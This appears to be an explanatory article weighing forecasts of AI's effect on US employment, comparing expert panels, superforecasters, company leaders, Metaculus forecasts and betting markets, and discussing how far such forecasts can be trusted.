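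The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI specialists, economists and others every month. Its median expert predicted that white-collar employment would grow 2 percent by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

Amodei's forecast is hard to score, even though it includes a number, because he said "could". The US unemployment rate was 4.6 percent in November 2025, according to My Valley Jobs Today's *From AI bubble fears to the job market’s ‘Great Freeze’*. It would have to more than double by 2030 to reach the bottom of his range.

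### Who predicted AI progress best

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

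Todd writes about AI and answered LEAP's questions as a panelist, so some of the forecasts in the review are Todd's own. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

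Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to another survey were mostly close. The median forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath score was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent, but the forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario with many numerical predictions in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

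Company leaders have the best record on AI progress in Todd's comparison, but that doesn't make them good forecasters of unemployment. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The superforecasters and the public made the worst forecasts of AI progress but were right about its economic effect so far. They deserve little credit for the economic forecast, because a naive model that predicted no change would also have been right.

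Expecting slow AI progress explains only part of why the economists forecast smaller losses than Amodei. If they became certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for labor force participation in 2030 would fall from 61.0 to 59.1 percent, a difference of about 5 million people. That would be a serious loss, but much smaller than the one Amodei described. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive.

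The probabilities that superforecasters and economists gave the scenarios look out of date. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario a 45 percent chance and the rapid one 12.6 percent, while economists gave them 38.6 and 14 percent. AI can already complete about two fifths of a varied set of freelance projects, so it will probably meet the slow scenario's standard for software work well before 2030. The scenario's standard for robots, unloading dishwashers in some homes, is harder to judge.

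### What can be scored now

None of the Hub's occupation forecasts has resolved, because the earliest are for 2027. Among the 2027 forecasts, the median is a fall of 1.4 percent from 2025 for software developers and a rise of 3.5 percent for registered nurses. The predicted change for developers is so small that even a correct forecast would be barely more accurate than assuming no change.

The main forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues also can't be checked before 2030. The first that can be checked are respondents' estimates of the chance that the US would adopt each of six policies by the end of 2026. The economists' medians ranged from under 1 percent for a job guarantee to 15 percent for a huge federal AI program. Labor force participation had already fallen to 62 percent by February 2026, the level that the public and the superforecasters expected for 2030. A single month is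 weak evidence, but both groups' forecasts will prove too high if participation is any lower in 2030.

Markets on unemployment have shorter horizons. *AI Employment Futures*, a personal website, lists contracts for 2026 on two betting platforms, with about $189,000 traded on Kalshi and $64,000 on Polymarket. A few traders could have moved prices in markets this small. According to My Valley Jobs Today, a panel of economists forecast at the start of the year, when the unemployment rate was 4.4 percent, that it would average 4.5 percent in December 2026. The December figure is not out yet, but it won't meaningfully separate the economists' forecast from a forecast of no change, because the two differ by only a tenth of a point.

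Forecasts of total employment can get the direction wrong even one month ahead. Forecasters expected the US to add 86,000 jobs in November 2026, but employment fell (*Jobs Were Expected to Climb by 86,000 in November. They Fell Instead*, International Business Times, 2026). This error is tiny in an economy with about 170 million jobs, and it is not evidence about AI. But it suggests that it will take a few more years of data to tell a 2 percent decline over ten years from ordinary ups and downs.

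### From short questions to ten-year ones

The case for trusting a forecasting platform rests on its record, which is good for the kinds of questions it usually asks. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with time horizons from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Metaculus acknowledges that questions on the Hub have longer time horizons than its average question and that past performance doesn't guarantee future accuracy.

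Forecasts will probably be less accurate over ten years. Election forecasters can learn from each result, but a forecaster of employment in 2035 gets no such feedback until the contest is over. The employment forecast also depends on other forecasts about what AI can do, how fast firms adopt it, what customers buy and how governments respond. One of the Hub's forecasters named government policy and how quickly workers adjust as the main uncertainties, and skill at forecasting technology won't help much with either.

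Todd's review is the most direct evidence that forecasting skill has limits. Superforecasters proved their skill mainly on geopolitical questions, where it is often wise to assume that little will change. The same habit may have led them to underestimate AI even over 18 months. It could work better for employment, which has changed slowly so far, but their forecasts would then stay accurate only while change remained slow.

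AI programs that forecast face the same uncertainty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best programs, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. A program could forecast all 830 occupations in the official statistics, while the Hub covers 15. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) notes that researchers still have to learn how the programs' success declines on less traditional questions.

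### Whether Metaculus is a lay crowd

Anyone may join Metaculus, which describes its results as the wisdom of the crowd, but the typical question on the Hub has about 38 forecasters. Five professionals would make up about an eighth of them, and may carry more than an eighth of the weight if they update their forecasts more often than the others. The rest chose to forecast in their free time, and nobody knows how many of them work in AI or economics. The group is therefore not a lay crowd of many ordinary people whose separate errors cancel out.

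The forecasters could also easily have read the research. The Hub's pages compare its forecasts with exposure indices, and Metaculus consulted that literature when it chose the occupations. If the forecasters and the indices both rank software developers near the top for job losses, the forecasters may have taken that view from the indices. Only disagreements between the two, such as those over teachers and warehouse workers, are clear evidence that the forecasters made a separate judgment.

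The 401 members of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey are closer to a lay crowd. The researchers recruited them through an online panel, regardless of their interest in forecasting, and paid them $30 or $40. But fewer than a third of the 1,395 people invited finished the survey, and people willing to spend a working day answering economic questions are unlikely to be typical.
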